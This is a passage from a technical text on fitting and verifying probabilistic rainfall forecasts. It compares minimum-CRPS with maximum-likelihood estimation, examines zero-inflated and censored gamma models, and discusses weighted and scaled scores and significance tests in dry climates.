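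Integration also checks a formula more precisely than sampling does. Detecting a mistake of 0.001 mm on the dry day by sampling would take about three million draws, because the standard error of the sample score would have to be about that small. But integration uses the same function G as the formula, so if a programmer has confused the rate with the scale in G, both can give the same wrong answer. A few thousand draws from a separate random number generator can reveal this mistake.

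Test cases for the mixture formula should include gammas with different rates. A likely mistake is to put β1 instead of β2 in the numerator of x, and equal rates would not reveal it because x is ½ either way. For the exponentials with means of 1 and 0.5, the mistake gives a distance of 0.5 instead of 5/6.

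## Fitting forecasts by minimising the CRPS

*Minimum-CRPS estimation* chooses the forecast parameters that give the lowest average CRPS over past cases. Maximum likelihood, the usual method in statistics, minimises the average logarithmic score instead. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, trace the use of minimum-CRPS estimation in weather forecasting to a 2005 article by Gneiting, Raftery, Westveld and Goldman. They add that later studies often found that it gave sharper and better calibrated forecasts than maximum likelihood.

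### From predictors to parameters

Suppose a weather ensemble has mean f and variance S² on a given day. A simple model for a gamma forecast with mean μ and variance σ² is

μ = a + b f and σ² = c + d S².

The coefficients a and b correct the ensemble's average error, while c and d correct its spread. The gamma forecast has shape μ²/σ² and rate μ/σ². With a = 0.4, b = 0.9, c = 2 and d = 1.2, an ensemble with a mean of 4 mm and a variance of 5 gives μ = 4 and σ² = 8. This is the forecast with shape 2 and rate 0.5 from the earlier examples, and it scores 0.67 mm if 4 mm falls.

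The forecaster computes this score for every past day, using that day's f and S² but the same four coefficients, and averages the scores. An optimiser then adjusts the coefficients until it can't find a lower average. To forecast tomorrow's rain, the forecaster puts tomorrow's f and S² into the two equations.

Scheuerer and Möller used this method for wind speeds at 286 German stations. Their ensemble had 20 members, each with its own physics, so giving every member its own coefficient would have meant 23 parameters per station, too many to estimate from 30 to 80 days of training data. They therefore fitted a simpler model at each station, with two coefficients for the mean and a constant variance. Then they pooled all the stations to estimate the members' weights and the effect of the ensemble's variance. They also constrained the parameters during optimisation. For example, the intercept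 a for the gamma distribution had to be positive because a gamma mean must be positive.

For rainfall, Scheuerer and Hamill first fit a censored, shifted gamma to the long-run distribution of amounts at each grid point and in each month. Call its mean and standard deviation before censoring μ_c and σ_c. The simplest version of their model for a particular day keeps the shift fixed and sets

μ = μ_c (a + b f/f_c) and σ = c σ_c √(μ/μ_c),

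where f is the ensemble mean, after an adjustment for systematic errors, and f_c is its long-run average. If the ensemble has no skill, the best fit is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, which returns the long-run distribution. The full model has eight coefficients. It adds the share of the ensemble that predicts rain, the moisture in the air and the ensemble's spread, and it lets μ rise more slowly when f is large. All these additions together raised the skill score relative to climatology by only 0.01 to 0.015.

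The optimiser also needs sensible starting values. Scheuerer and Hamill get theirs from the exponential distribution. The average wet-day amount then estimates μ, and the shift to the left is μ log(1/w), where w is the observed share of wet periods. They then reduce μ, because the best-fitting shape is usually below 1 and the exponential estimate is too high.

Minimising the CRPS does not prevent overfitting. When Scheuerer and Hamill trained a reduced model on one year of forecasts instead of eleven, the Brier skill score for precipitation above 25 mm fell by up to 0.1 at the shortest lead time, and the forecasts became overconfident. Adding data from 19 similar locations recovered some of the lost skill.

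### How the two fits differ

With enough data, minimising the average CRPS is the same as minimising the regret, ∫ (F − Q)² dx. Maximum likelihood instead minimises the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the forecast density. If the chosen family contains the true distribution, both methods find it. Otherwise they give different approximations.

The exponential distribution shows the difference with one parameter. Maximum likelihood sets the forecast mean m to the average outcome. Differentiating the exponential formula for the CRPS gives another condition: m must make

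the average of (1 + y/m) e^(−y/m) equal to ¾.

The table shows how the mean fitted to five wet days depends on the fifth day's rainfall when the other four days have 1, 2, 3 and 4 mm.

| Amount on the fifth day (mm) | Mean from maximum likelihood (mm) | Mean from minimum CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 22.0 | 6.6 |

Under the logarithmic score, an outcome's influence on m grows linearly with the amount. Under the CRPS, the slope with respect to m is 2(1 + y/m) e^(−y/m) − 3/2, which always lies between −3/2 and ½, so even a very large outcome has limited influence. Statisticians therefore call the CRPS fit *robust*. This is an advantage if the 100 mm reading came from a faulty gauge, but less clearly so if that much rain really fell.

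The CRPS fit's robustness comes with a loss of precision relative to maximum likelihood when the assumed family is correct. For exponential data, the variance of the minimum-CRPS estimate is 29/27 times that of the maximum likelihood estimate in large samples, so the CRPS fit needs about 7% more data for the same precision.

As a result, maximum likelihood can give the better CRPS on new data. With a true mean of 1 mm and 50 past cases, the expected regret is about 0.0050 mm for maximum likelihood and 0.0054 mm for minimum CRPS. The difference is negligible in practice, but it shows that fitting with a score guarantees the best result on that score only for the data used in the fit.

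### Zeros and traces in the likelihood

For a zero-inflated gamma forecast, the logarithmic score is

−log p0 if y = 0, and
−log(w g(y)) if y > 0,

where g is the gamma density. The upper line uses a probability and the lower one a density per millimetre. Switching to inches would lower the score of every wet day by log 25.4, or about 3.2, without changing the dry days. This affects all forecasts of the same data equally, so it changes neither the fit nor the ranking.

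The log-likelihood of past data splits into a part that depends only on the chance of rain and a part that depends only on the gamma parameters. If the chance of rain and the gamma parameters are constant, maximum likelihood sets p0, the probability of a dry day, to the observed share of dry days and fits the gamma to the wet days alone. The CRPS does not split in this way, so a poor distribution of amounts can distort the fitted chance of rain.

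Suppose it rains on 60% of days and wet-day amounts follow a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 4 mm. A forecaster with a very long record fits a zero-inflated exponential, which has the wrong shape.

| | Chance of rain | Wet-day mean (mm) | Chance of more than 1 mm | Regret (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 4.00 | 55% | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 60% | 4.00 | 47% | 0.020 |
| Minimum CRPS | 71% | 3.56 | 53% | 0.008 |

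The exponential distribution puts too much probability on light falls, which makes its chance of exceeding 1 mm too low. The CRPS fit offsets this by setting the chance of rain too high. It has lower regret than the likelihood fit and is more accurate at 1 mm, but the likelihood fit is better for someone who only wants to know whether it will rain.

Tiny positive amounts cause a separate problem for the likelihood. As the amount approaches zero, the logarithmic score of a gamma forecast falls without limit if the shape is below 1 and rises without limit if the shape is above 1. Both forecasts in the next table have a 40% chance of a dry day and a wet-day mean of 4 mm.

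| Recorded amount (mm) | Logarithmic score, shape 0.5 | Logarithmic score, shape 2 | CRPS, shape 2 (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.900 |
| 0.000001 | −4.78 | 15.71 | 0.900 |
| 0.001 | −1.33 | 8.81 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | −0.18 | 6.51 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 4.25 | 0.880 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 3.41 | 0.851 |

Software can produce rainfall values too small to measure, such as a millionth of a millimetre, when it interpolates rainfall onto a grid or converts its units. Unlike the CRPS, the logarithmic score treats these values as completely different from zero.

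A few traces can therefore change the fitted shape. Suppose five days have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 mm. If a sixth day is recorded as zero, maximum likelihood gives the wet-day gamma a shape of 1.87. The shape drops to 1.07 if the sixth day is recorded as 0.25 mm, to 0.59 if it is 0.01 mm and to 0.27 if it is 0.000001 mm. For any fixed forecast, switching between these four values changes the average CRPS over the six days by at most 0.04 mm.

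The remedy is to use the probability of the recorded value instead of the density. If a gauge cannot register less than 0.1 mm, a record below that limit means only that the amount was between 0 and 0.1 mm, so its score should be −log F(0.1). For the forecast with shape 0.5, this is 0.74, whether the file contains 0 or 0.000001. A record of 5.0 mm, rounded to the nearest 0.1 mm, scores −log[F(5.05) − F(4.95)]. These scores cannot be negative, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

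With a censored distribution, the logarithmic score is −log F(0) at zero and minus the logarithm of the uncensored density above zero. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2017) fit rainfall models this way in *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*. As with the censored, shifted gamma, the density just above zero is finite, so trace amounts of rain do little to distort the fit.

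### Comparisons of the two losses

Testing the choice of loss (the score that the fit minimises) requires fitting the same distribution to the same data in both ways. Gebetsberger and colleagues did this thoroughly in 2018, but for temperature. They used 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations from 11 stations in central Europe between 2011 and 2016, with forecasts up to four days ahead from the 50-member ECMWF ensemble. For each of 311 combinations of station and lead time, they fitted normal, logistic and Student's t distributions by both methods and tested them on data left out of the fit.

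At an Alpine site, fitting a normal distribution by maximum likelihood gave forecasts that were too wide, because a normal distribution can allow for occasional large errors only by widening everywhere. Minimising the CRPS gave forecasts that were sharper and better calibrated in the middle, but too many outcomes fell in their extreme tails. With the Student's t distribution, whose tails can be heavier, both methods gave nearly the same well-calibrated forecasts.

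Changing the distribution also helped the maximum likelihood fits more often than the minimum CRPS fits. Replacing the normal distribution with the logistic improved the CRPS in 76% of the 311 cases under maximum likelihood and in 59% under minimum CRPS. For the Student's t distribution, the figures were 86% and 80%.

Gebetsberger and colleagues then simulated 5,000 temperatures from logistic distributions with known coefficients, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted logistic distributions, both methods recovered the true coefficients on average, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted normal distributions instead, the two methods gave different estimates of the spread, regardless of the amount of data. The researchers conclude that a difference between the two fits suggests the distribution is wrong. Fitting both ways is therefore an easy check,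 although agreement does not prove that the distribution is right.

The evidence for rainfall is more limited. Scheuerer and Hamill report that minimum CRPS did slightly better than maximum likelihood for their censored, shifted gamma, and that maximum likelihood tended to produce forecasts that were too wide. Baran and Nemoda found that maximum likelihood worsened almost all of their verification scores for a similar model. Neither paper gives numbers for these comparisons. Baran and Nemoda also call it obvious that maximum likelihood cannot give the better CRPS, but this is certain only on the training data, and they tested on later days.

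Their results fit the pattern from temperature, since a censored gamma only approximates real rainfall. A more suitable distribution might have closed the gap, but neither pair reports fitting a second family by both methods. Dourado Filho and colleagues found the opposite with neural networks, where training on the gamma likelihood beat training on the ranked probability score with the same architecture. However, their comparison changes the form of the forecast as well as the loss, because the network trained on the ranked probability score assigned probabilities to bins instead of using a gamma.

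For rainfall, then, the case for minimum CRPS rests more on its tolerance of traces and outliers than on measured gains.

### Comparisons of distributions

Other studies keep the loss fixed and change the distribution. The table gives their average CRPS, except for Tyrol, where it gives the median over stations and lead times.

| Data and loss | Distribution | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| German wind speed at 12:00 UTC (m/s), minimum CRPS | Truncated logistic | 0.676 |
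| | Truncated normal | 0.680 |
| | Gamma | 0.683 |
| | Raw ensemble | 0.960 |
| Pacific Northwest daily rain (mm), minimum CRPS | Censored, shifted gamma | 2.252 |
| | Censored extreme-value | 2.283 |
| | Raw ensemble | 2.929 |
| Hungarian daily rain (mm), minimum CRPS | Censored, shifted gamma | 0.465 |
| | Censored extreme-value | 0.477 |
| | Raw ensemble | 0.485 |
| Tyrol daily rain (mm), maximum likelihood | Censored logistic | 1.193 |
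| | Censored normal | 1.211 |
| | Raw ensemble | 1.614 |

The wind figures are from Scheuerer and Möller, for forecasts throughout 2012 with a training period of 70 days. Statistical correction improved the raw ensemble's score by almost 30%, while the choice of distribution changed the score by only 1%. The gamma scored worst at every training length they tried. It fitted the upper tail better than the truncated normal did, but its skewness made very low wind speeds too unlikely. Weighting the members equally and ignoring the ensemble's variance worsened the score by about 0.005 m/s, roughly as much as choosing a worse distribution did.

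Baran and Nemoda compared the censored, shifted gamma with the extreme-value distribution on 20,522 forecasts for 83 stations in the Pacific Northwest in 2008, and 1,180 forecasts for ten Hungarian cities in the winter of 2010–11. The gamma had a significantly lower CRPS in both regions but was worse at predicting whether it would rain. Its Brier skill scores relative to the raw ensemble were 0.393 in the Pacific Northwest and 0.094 in Hungary, compared with 0.403 and 0.166 for the extreme-value distribution. Its PIT histograms were also less uniform.

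They also tested Bayesian model averaging, which gives each ensemble member its own point mass at zero and gamma distribution, then mixes them. Its CRPS was 2.357 mm in the Pacific Northwest and 0.532 mm in Hungary, where it did worse than the raw ensemble. This is weak evidence against mixtures or zero inflation, because Bayesian model averaging differs from the censored models in its loss as well as its structure. It normally estimates its weights by maximum likelihood.

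The Tyrol figures are from Gebetsberger and colleagues' rainfall study, which used ten stations in the Alps and the 51-member ECMWF ensemble. The logistic distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, improved the CRPS by about 1.5%. This advantage disappeared when the researchers changed two other parts of the model. They related the logarithms of the forecast's scale and the ensemble's spread, and used separate parameters for days when no member predicted rain. The censored normal then scored 1.192 mm and the censored logistic still scored 1.193 mm. A comparison of distributions therefore also depends on the equations that link their parameters to the ensemble.

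Scheuerer and Hamill compared their fitted distribution with the nonparametric *analog* method, which finds past dates with similar forecasts and uses the rainfall observed on those dates as the new forecast. They tested both methods on 12-hour rainfall across the contiguous United States from 2002 to 2013, up to six days ahead, forecasting each year with a model trained on the other eleven. The censored, shifted gamma had higher Brier skill scores for rainfall above 1, 10 and 25 mm.

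Both methods were reliable at short lead times, but the gamma method more often gave high probabilities of heavy rain. Close analogs for heavy rain are rare, whereas a fitted distribution can extrapolate from more ordinary days. This is evidence for using a parametric model when data are scarce, but not for fitting it with any particular loss.

### Rainfall networks in 2026

A neural network can replace the regression equations. It has many more parameters, but it is also trained by minimising the average score over past cases. *Observation Assimilation Transformer Probabilistic Weather Analysis from Sparse Station Observations* (Donner, Cattaneo and colleagues, October 2026) trains a network on the exact CRPS. The network uses a weather model's output, the local terrain and measurements from nearby stations to estimate the current hour's temperature and rainfall at places without a weather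 station.

For rainfall it uses a zero-inflated log-normal distribution. If the logarithm of the wet amount has standard deviation s and the mean wet amount is μ, the loss is

CRPS(F, y) = p0 y + w CRPS(G, y) − 2 p0 w μ (1 − Φ(s/√2)),

where G is the log-normal distribution of wet amounts and Φ the standard normal distribution function. This is the three-term formula for zero-inflated forecasts, because the score of a log-normal forecast at zero is 2μ(1 − Φ(s/√2)). The formula needs no function more complicated than Φ, which training libraries can differentiate, so it avoids the missing derivative with respect to the gamma's shape.

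During training, the network receives the measurements from a random 80% of the stations and predicts those at the rest. A tenth of the loss comes from predictions it makes without any measurements. Donner and colleagues tested it on a later year and on stations not used in training, 60 in Switzerland and 710 across Europe.

| Method | CRPS for hourly rain, Switzerland (mm) | CRPS for hourly rain, Europe (mm) |
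|---|---|---|
| Observation Assimilation Transformer | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Gridded transformer neural process | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Network without station measurements | 0.092 | 0.065 |
| Gaussian process with deep kernel | 0.101 | 0.074 |
| Gaussian process | 0.111 | 0.076 |
| Interpolated weather model | 0.146 | 0.106 |

The network also worked in a region it had not trained on. After training on European stations outside Switzerland and its surroundings, it scored 0.069 mm in that excluded region, compared with 0.096 mm for the version without measurements and 0.141 mm for a weather model with a 1 km grid.

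Donner and colleagues trained all the competing models on the CRPS too, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of the loss. The Gaussian processes did worse than the network without measurements, even though they could use the nearby stations. One possible reason is that they model the logarithm of the rainfall plus 0.001, with no point mass at zero. On that scale, 0 and 0.1 mm are about as far apart as 0.1 and 10 mm, so a CRPS computed on the logarithms is again very sensitive to traces of rain. But the Gaussian processes also differ from the network in other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of the transformation.

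Other recent systems still use the likelihood. Hamill used it for his gamma mixtures. In *From Drops to Grid*, Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues (2026) used the zero-inflated gamma likelihood given above to train a network that maps hourly rainfall over Denmark from private weather stations and radar. The network predicts p0, the shape and the rate for every cell of a 4 km grid. At private stations left out of the training, it had a CRPS of 0.026 mm, compared with 0.027 to 0.034 mm for four other networks. At official stations it scored 0.023 mm, the same as the best of the four.

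Pablos Sarabia and colleagues retrained the other networks with the same likelihood, so their comparison tests the architecture rather than the likelihood. Their CRPS is lower than that of Donner and colleagues, but this is not evidence for the likelihood either, because the two studies used different places, periods and stations.

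## What the score under-weights

The CRPS integrates squared errors in probability over millimetres of rain, so it gives little weight to dry places and to the chance of rare extremes. In dry climates, even large forecast errors can take years of data to detect.

### Places with small amounts

In the exponential example, a forecast mean 10% too high had a regret of 0.0024 mm when the true mean was 1 mm. The same relative error has a regret of 0.024 mm when the true mean is 10 mm, so an average over two places with these means mostly reflects the wetter one.

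Suppose one forecaster is exactly right in the drier place and 10% too high in the wetter one, and a second is exactly right in the wetter place and 30% too high in the drier one. Under the CRPS, the first has an average regret of 0.0119 mm and the second 0.0098 mm, so the second ranks higher even though its relative error is three times as large. Under the logarithmic score, the first ranks higher, with an average regret of 0.0022 compared with 0.0158 for the second.

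Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score *locally scale invariant* if it gives the same penalty to small errors of the same size relative to the true distribution's spread, whatever that spread is. The logarithmic score has this property. Under the CRPS, the penalty for such an error is proportional to the spread. This uneven weighting can also arise when all the data come from one region. If an analyst tests a spatial model by predicting each station from the others, the isolated stations count the most because their predictions are the most uncertain.

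Users sometimes want a scale-dependent score. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases by county, treating all relative errors alike would give a person in a small county more weight than one in a large county. A reservoir manager may likewise care about total millimetres. But Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin point out in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* that towns build their infrastructure for local rainfall, so accuracy can matter equally in dry and wet places.

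### Skill scores and the scaled CRPS

The usual remedy is the skill score, 1 − S/S_ref, where S and S_ref are the mean scores of the forecast and the reference. A single skill score computed from averages over all places does not help, because the wet places dominate both averages. Averaging the skill scores of individual places balances wet and dry places, but the result is generally improper because S_ref depends on the outcomes.

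Dividing a forecast's CRPS by a reference's distorts the score most when an analyst does it separately for each day. An exponential reference with mean 1 mm scores 0.19 if rainfall equals its median and 1.60 if 3 mm falls. An outcome at the median then counts about eight times as much as one of 3 mm, so forecasters gain by moving their distributions towards the reference's median. The distortion is small if the analyst divides averages over many days instead. An analyst can avoid it entirely by fixing each place's divisor in advance, for example as climatology's mean CRPS over earlier years, because multiplying a proper score by a positive constant leaves it proper.

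A fixed divisor cannot adjust for differences in uncertainty between days at the same place. Bolin and Wallin's *scaled CRPS* does this by using the forecast's own mean difference, D = E|X − X'|. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

E|X − y|/D + ½ log D.

The first term alone would reward vague forecasts, since a large D shrinks it, and the logarithm offsets this. To see that the score is proper, write D_Q for the mean difference of the true distribution Q. The regret of the ordinary CRPS cannot be negative, so the average distance between forecast and outcome is at least ½(D + D_Q). The expected scaled score is therefore at least

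½ + D_Q/(2D) + ½ log D,

which is smallest at D = D_Q. The true distribution attains this minimum.

With exponential distributions, a mean 10% too high worsens the expected scaled CRPS by 0.0044 at any scale, and the scaled CRPS ranks the two forecasters above in the same order as the logarithmic score. Bolin and Wallin also simulated 500 series of 600 values whose spread drifted over time. The ordinary CRPS identified the correct model considerably less often than the scaled CRPS and the logarithmic score, which performed almost identically. *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) describes a compromise, a score whose penalty for a given relative error grows with the square root of the scale.

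The scaled CRPS is a poor choice for very dry places. If the forecast wet-day amount has a gamma distribution with shape 2 and mean 4 mm, and 4 mm falls, the scaled score is 49 when the forecast chance of rain was 1% and 498 when it was 0.1%. The ordinary CRPS barely changes, from 3.94 mm to 3.99 mm. A few unexpected wet days can therefore dominate an average of scaled scores. A forecast with a 0% chance of rain has no scaled score, because D is zero. For rainfall, dividing by a fixed value for each place seems safer.

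### Rare large amounts

Suppose it rains every day, and on 99% of days the amount follows a gamma distribution. The other 1% are storm days, when the amount follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 mm. A forecaster has both distributions right but gives storms a probability of only 0.1%. Daily rainfall exceeds 100 mm about once every two years, but the forecast implies once every 20 years.

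| Amount (mm) | True chance of more | Forecast chance of more | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41.1% | 40.7% | 0.000022 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.000049 |
| 50 | 0.37% | 0.037% | 0.000011 |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.014% | 0.0000015 |

The regret, the area under the squared gap, is 0.0016 mm, less than a thousandth of the unavoidable score of 1.93 mm. Only about 2% of it comes from thresholds above 100 mm. An error of about 3% in the ordinary amounts would add as much to the score as this tenfold error in the chance of an extreme.

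Taillardat and colleagues proved that, for any true distribution, a forecast can have a different kind of tail and still have an expected CRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values. They mix a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. The heavier tail dominates far enough out, however small λ is, but the mixture's expected score approaches that of the true distribution as λ shrinks. For the CRPS, the mixture's regret is λ² times that of the heavier-tailed distribution, so it is a millionth as large when λ = 0.001.

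The result covers the *extreme value index*, which describes how slowly a tail decays and is used to extrapolate beyond the data. Brehmer and Strokorb note that most users want a quantity less far into the tail, such as a high quantile, which scores can assess. But average scores may vary so much that samples of practical size are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same two warnings about its own use of proper scores.

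Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the argument would also rule out scoring forecasts when the variance is of interest, since a tiny admixture can change the variance by any amount. If λ is so small that the data contain no draws from the admixture, no method can detect it. This is a good answer to the theorem, but it does not justify the CRPS's insensitivity in the storm example. Over ten years, the true distribution implies about five days above 100 mm, and the forecast implies 0.5. Counting those days would raise suspicion while the difference in CRPS is still negligible.

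The choice of distribution therefore needs a separate check. In *A spliced Gamma-Generalized Pareto model for short-term extreme wind speed probabilistic forecasting*, Castro-Camilo, Huser and Rue (2019) warn that a gamma tail decays exponentially and can understate extremes if the true tail is heavier. They use a gamma distribution for ordinary wind speeds, model the chance of exceeding a high threshold separately, and use a generalised Pareto distribution for the excess.

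### Weighting the thresholds

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* puts a weight ω(x), which is never negative, inside the integral:

∫ ω(x) (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The weight depends on the threshold x, not the outcome y, so the score avoids the error of selecting cases by outcome. Its regret, ∫ ω (F − Q)² dx, is never negative and is zero when the forecast is the true distribution, so the score is proper.

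The most common weight is 1 above some amount t and 0 below it. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) explain in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* that the resulting score equals the ordinary CRPS after raising every forecast value and outcome below t to t. For a gamma forecast, this amounts to shifting the distribution left by t and censoring it at zero, so the closed form for the censored, shifted gamma applies. With shape 2, rate 0.5 and t = 2 mm, the score is 0.88 mm for any outcome up to 2 mm and 1.46 mm for an outcome of 6 mm. The three-term formula can then add a point mass at zero.

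In the storm example with t = 20 mm, the weighting almost eliminates the penalty for the 3% error in ordinary amounts, while the error in the chance of storms adds 0.0009 mm to the score. The penalty still depends on the square of the error, however, and the regret is still only 0.3% of the unavoidable score.

The threshold-weighted CRPS ignores how the forecast distributes probability below the threshold t. If t is 20 mm, a forecaster could replace all amounts below 20 mm with zero and get the same score. This is especially risky if the score is also used for fitting, as in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024). A weight of 1 below t and 2 above it avoids the problem. The resulting score is the ordinary CRPS plus the threshold-weighted one, and it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

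Places with heavier extremes still dominate an average score. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues combine the two remedies by applying the scaled formula to the raised values. The combined score is proper and treats relative errors alike above the threshold t. It is undefined if a forecast gives no probability to amounts above t, which can easily happen with an ensemble.

The choice of threshold t can change how forecasters rank. Taillardat and colleagues simulated exponential outcomes whose mean varied from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's mean but overstated it by 50%, and another always issued the long-run distribution. The first scored better with t at the 87.5% quantile of the outcomes, and the second scored better with t at the 97.5% quantile. Forecasters who choose t after seeing the results can therefore pick a value that improves their ranking.

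*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses this score to compare an AI model with a high-resolution physical model. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) extends it to models that issue single values. The extension first removes possible biases, so the result describes the models' potential rather than the forecasts they issue. In a rainfall example in *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), giving more weight to large amounts increased the relative advantage of three statistically corrected forecasts over the raw ensemble, but the three still scored almost the same.

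### Testing a difference in a dry climate

To test whether one forecast is better than another, take the difference between their scores on each day. Let d be the mean of these differences over n days and s their standard deviation. If the days are independent and n is large, the ratio

z = d / (s/√n)

lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time when the forecasts are equally good on average. Pairing the scores by day matters because both forecasts tend to score badly on the same days, and this shared variation cancels in the differences.

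Neighbouring days are often correlated. The Diebold-Mariano test allows for this by adding twice the sum of the covariances between days to s². If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.3 and decays geometrically with lag, the test needs 86% more days for the same precision. Stations in one region are correlated too, so it is safer to average the differences over stations first and treat each day as one observation.

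In a place where it rains on 10% of days, a correct forecast with the same gamma amounts scores 0.025 mm on a dry day and 3.44 mm on a day with 4 mm of rain. Dry days make up 90% of the sample but contribute only 6% of the mean score. The table compares this forecast with one that overstates all amounts by 20%, and assumes that days are independent.

| Chance of rain | Mean difference (mm) | Standard deviation of daily differences (mm) | Days until the expected z is 2 |
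|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0545 | 0.411 | 230 |
| 10% | 0.00054 | 0.019 | 4,700 |

Between the two rows, the mean difference falls to a hundredth of its value because amount errors are weighted by w², but the standard deviation falls only to about a twentieth. Even with almost 13 years of data, the test has only about an even chance of detecting the error in the dry place. An insignificant difference in a dry climate is therefore weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

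Scoring the amount distribution separately on wet days, as the two-part score does, would halve the wait to about 2,300 days, about 230 of them wet. Reporting this score beside the Brier score for occurrence also shows which part of a forecast needs work.

The same approach works for a high threshold, with one score for whether the amount exceeds it and another for the size of the excess. Allen and colleagues describe such a combination, but their printed formula counts the Brier score only on days when the amount stays at or below the threshold. Forecasters could then reduce their penalty by always giving exceedance a probability near zero. The Brier score must count on every day, as it does in Ólafsdóttir and colleagues' general version. Allen and colleagues prefer the threshold-weighted CRPS for extremes, partly because on days without an exceedance it also penalises forecasts according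 to how far above the threshold they place probability.

In the storm example, the expected z reaches 2 after about 4,300 days with the ordinary CRPS and 3,900 with the version weighted above 20 mm. The weighting makes the difference larger relative to the score but adds little power to the test. Lerch and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions, to argue that tests based on the unweighted logarithmic score should work best even when extremes are of interest. The logarithmic score requires forecasts with usable densities, which ensembles lack.

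Differences in scale also weaken the test. In simulations by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, with 1,000 days in each test, the scaled CRPS detected exaggerated forecasts more often than the ordinary CRPS, which lost power as the daily means varied more.

### Root-mean-square error and other measures

The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between a single-valued forecast and the outcome. The best single value under this measure is the mean, which for the dry place above is 0.4 mm every day, although most days are dry and most wet days bring far more. Under the absolute error, the best value is the median, which is zero. The main advantage of the CRPS over both measures is that it can score a forecast that includes the 10% chance of rain, which a single value leaves out.

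Hunt (2025), in *Stop using root-mean-square error as a precipitation target!*, objects to training neural networks on squared error because it implicitly assumes normal, symmetric errors. It tolerates negative rainfall and ignores the point mass at zero. He proposes the *Tweedie deviance*, which comes from a family of distributions with variance proportional to μ^p, where μ is the mean. For p between 1 and 2 these distributions have a point mass at zero and a density above it. For an outcome y the deviance is

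2[y^(2−p)/((1−p)(2−p)) − yμ^(1−p)/(1−p) + μ^(2−p)/(2−p)].

Hunt estimated p to be 1.18 for five-minute totals at Reading in England, 1.57 to 1.85 for daily totals across his data sets, and close to 2 for monthly totals. At p = 1.5, the family is Gross and Möller's model of random showers.

Like the expected squared error, the expected deviance is lowest when μ is the true mean. Hunt's proposal therefore changes how errors are weighted, but the network still outputs a single number. The table shows how much the penalty for the same relative error increases when all amounts are ten times larger.

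| Measure | What it grades | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 100 times |
| Absolute error | Median | 10 times |
| CRPS | Whole distribution | 10 times |
| Tweedie deviance, p = 1.5 | Mean | 3.2 times |
| Scaled CRPS | Whole distribution | None |
| Logarithmic score | Whole distribution | None |

Squared error penalises a 50 mm miss on a single day a hundred times as much as a 5 mm miss, contrary to Hunt's further claim that it under-penalises failures on rare heavy events. His networks still improved with the new loss. A network that adds detail to coarse rainfall maps around Beijing identified about 60% of amounts above the 99th percentile when trained with it, compared with 50% when trained on RMSE. In short-range forecasts for Kolkata, the average error on wet pixels fell by about 2% at the first half-hour step and 16% at the fourth.

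Both of these measures select cases by outcome, so a network could improve them by predicting more rain everywhere. Hunt also reports how often the Kolkata network correctly predicts dry pixels. This rate guards against that problem, and it improved too. He lists the CRPS as a measure for checking forecasts and says that such measures don't settle which training loss to use. But the CRPS can itself be the loss for networks that output a distribution, as in Donner and colleagues' work.

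### Choosing a score for the user

A simulation by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues shows how much can depend on the choice. The outcomes were again exponential with a mean that varied from day to day. One forecaster knew each day's mean but overstated it by 80%, and the other always issued the long-run distribution. Their mean CRPS was 23% and 14% worse than that of an ideal forecaster, so the long-run distribution won. Under the scaled CRPS the figures were 13% and 14%, and the exaggerating forecaster won narrowly. (The paper's text states the two rankings the wrong way round, but its table is consistent with the formulas.)

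Both scores are proper, and an ideal forecaster would win under either. Real forecasts all have faults, and the choice of score determines how much each fault counts. Users who can correct a consistent exaggeration may prefer the first forecaster, while those who take the probabilities at face value may do better with the second. Gneiting and Ranjan argue that the score should be specified in advance, and Taillardat and colleagues cite the view that users should choose it, because forecasters have an interest in the result.

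Many users could not say which weights they want. Taillardat and colleagues cite a survey in which 81% of users of probabilistic forecasts relied on experience or rules of thumb rather than a calculation of costs and losses. For a public rainfall forecast, the ordinary CRPS is a reasonable default if the forecaster also publishes results for each place and Brier scores at the amounts that trigger warnings.
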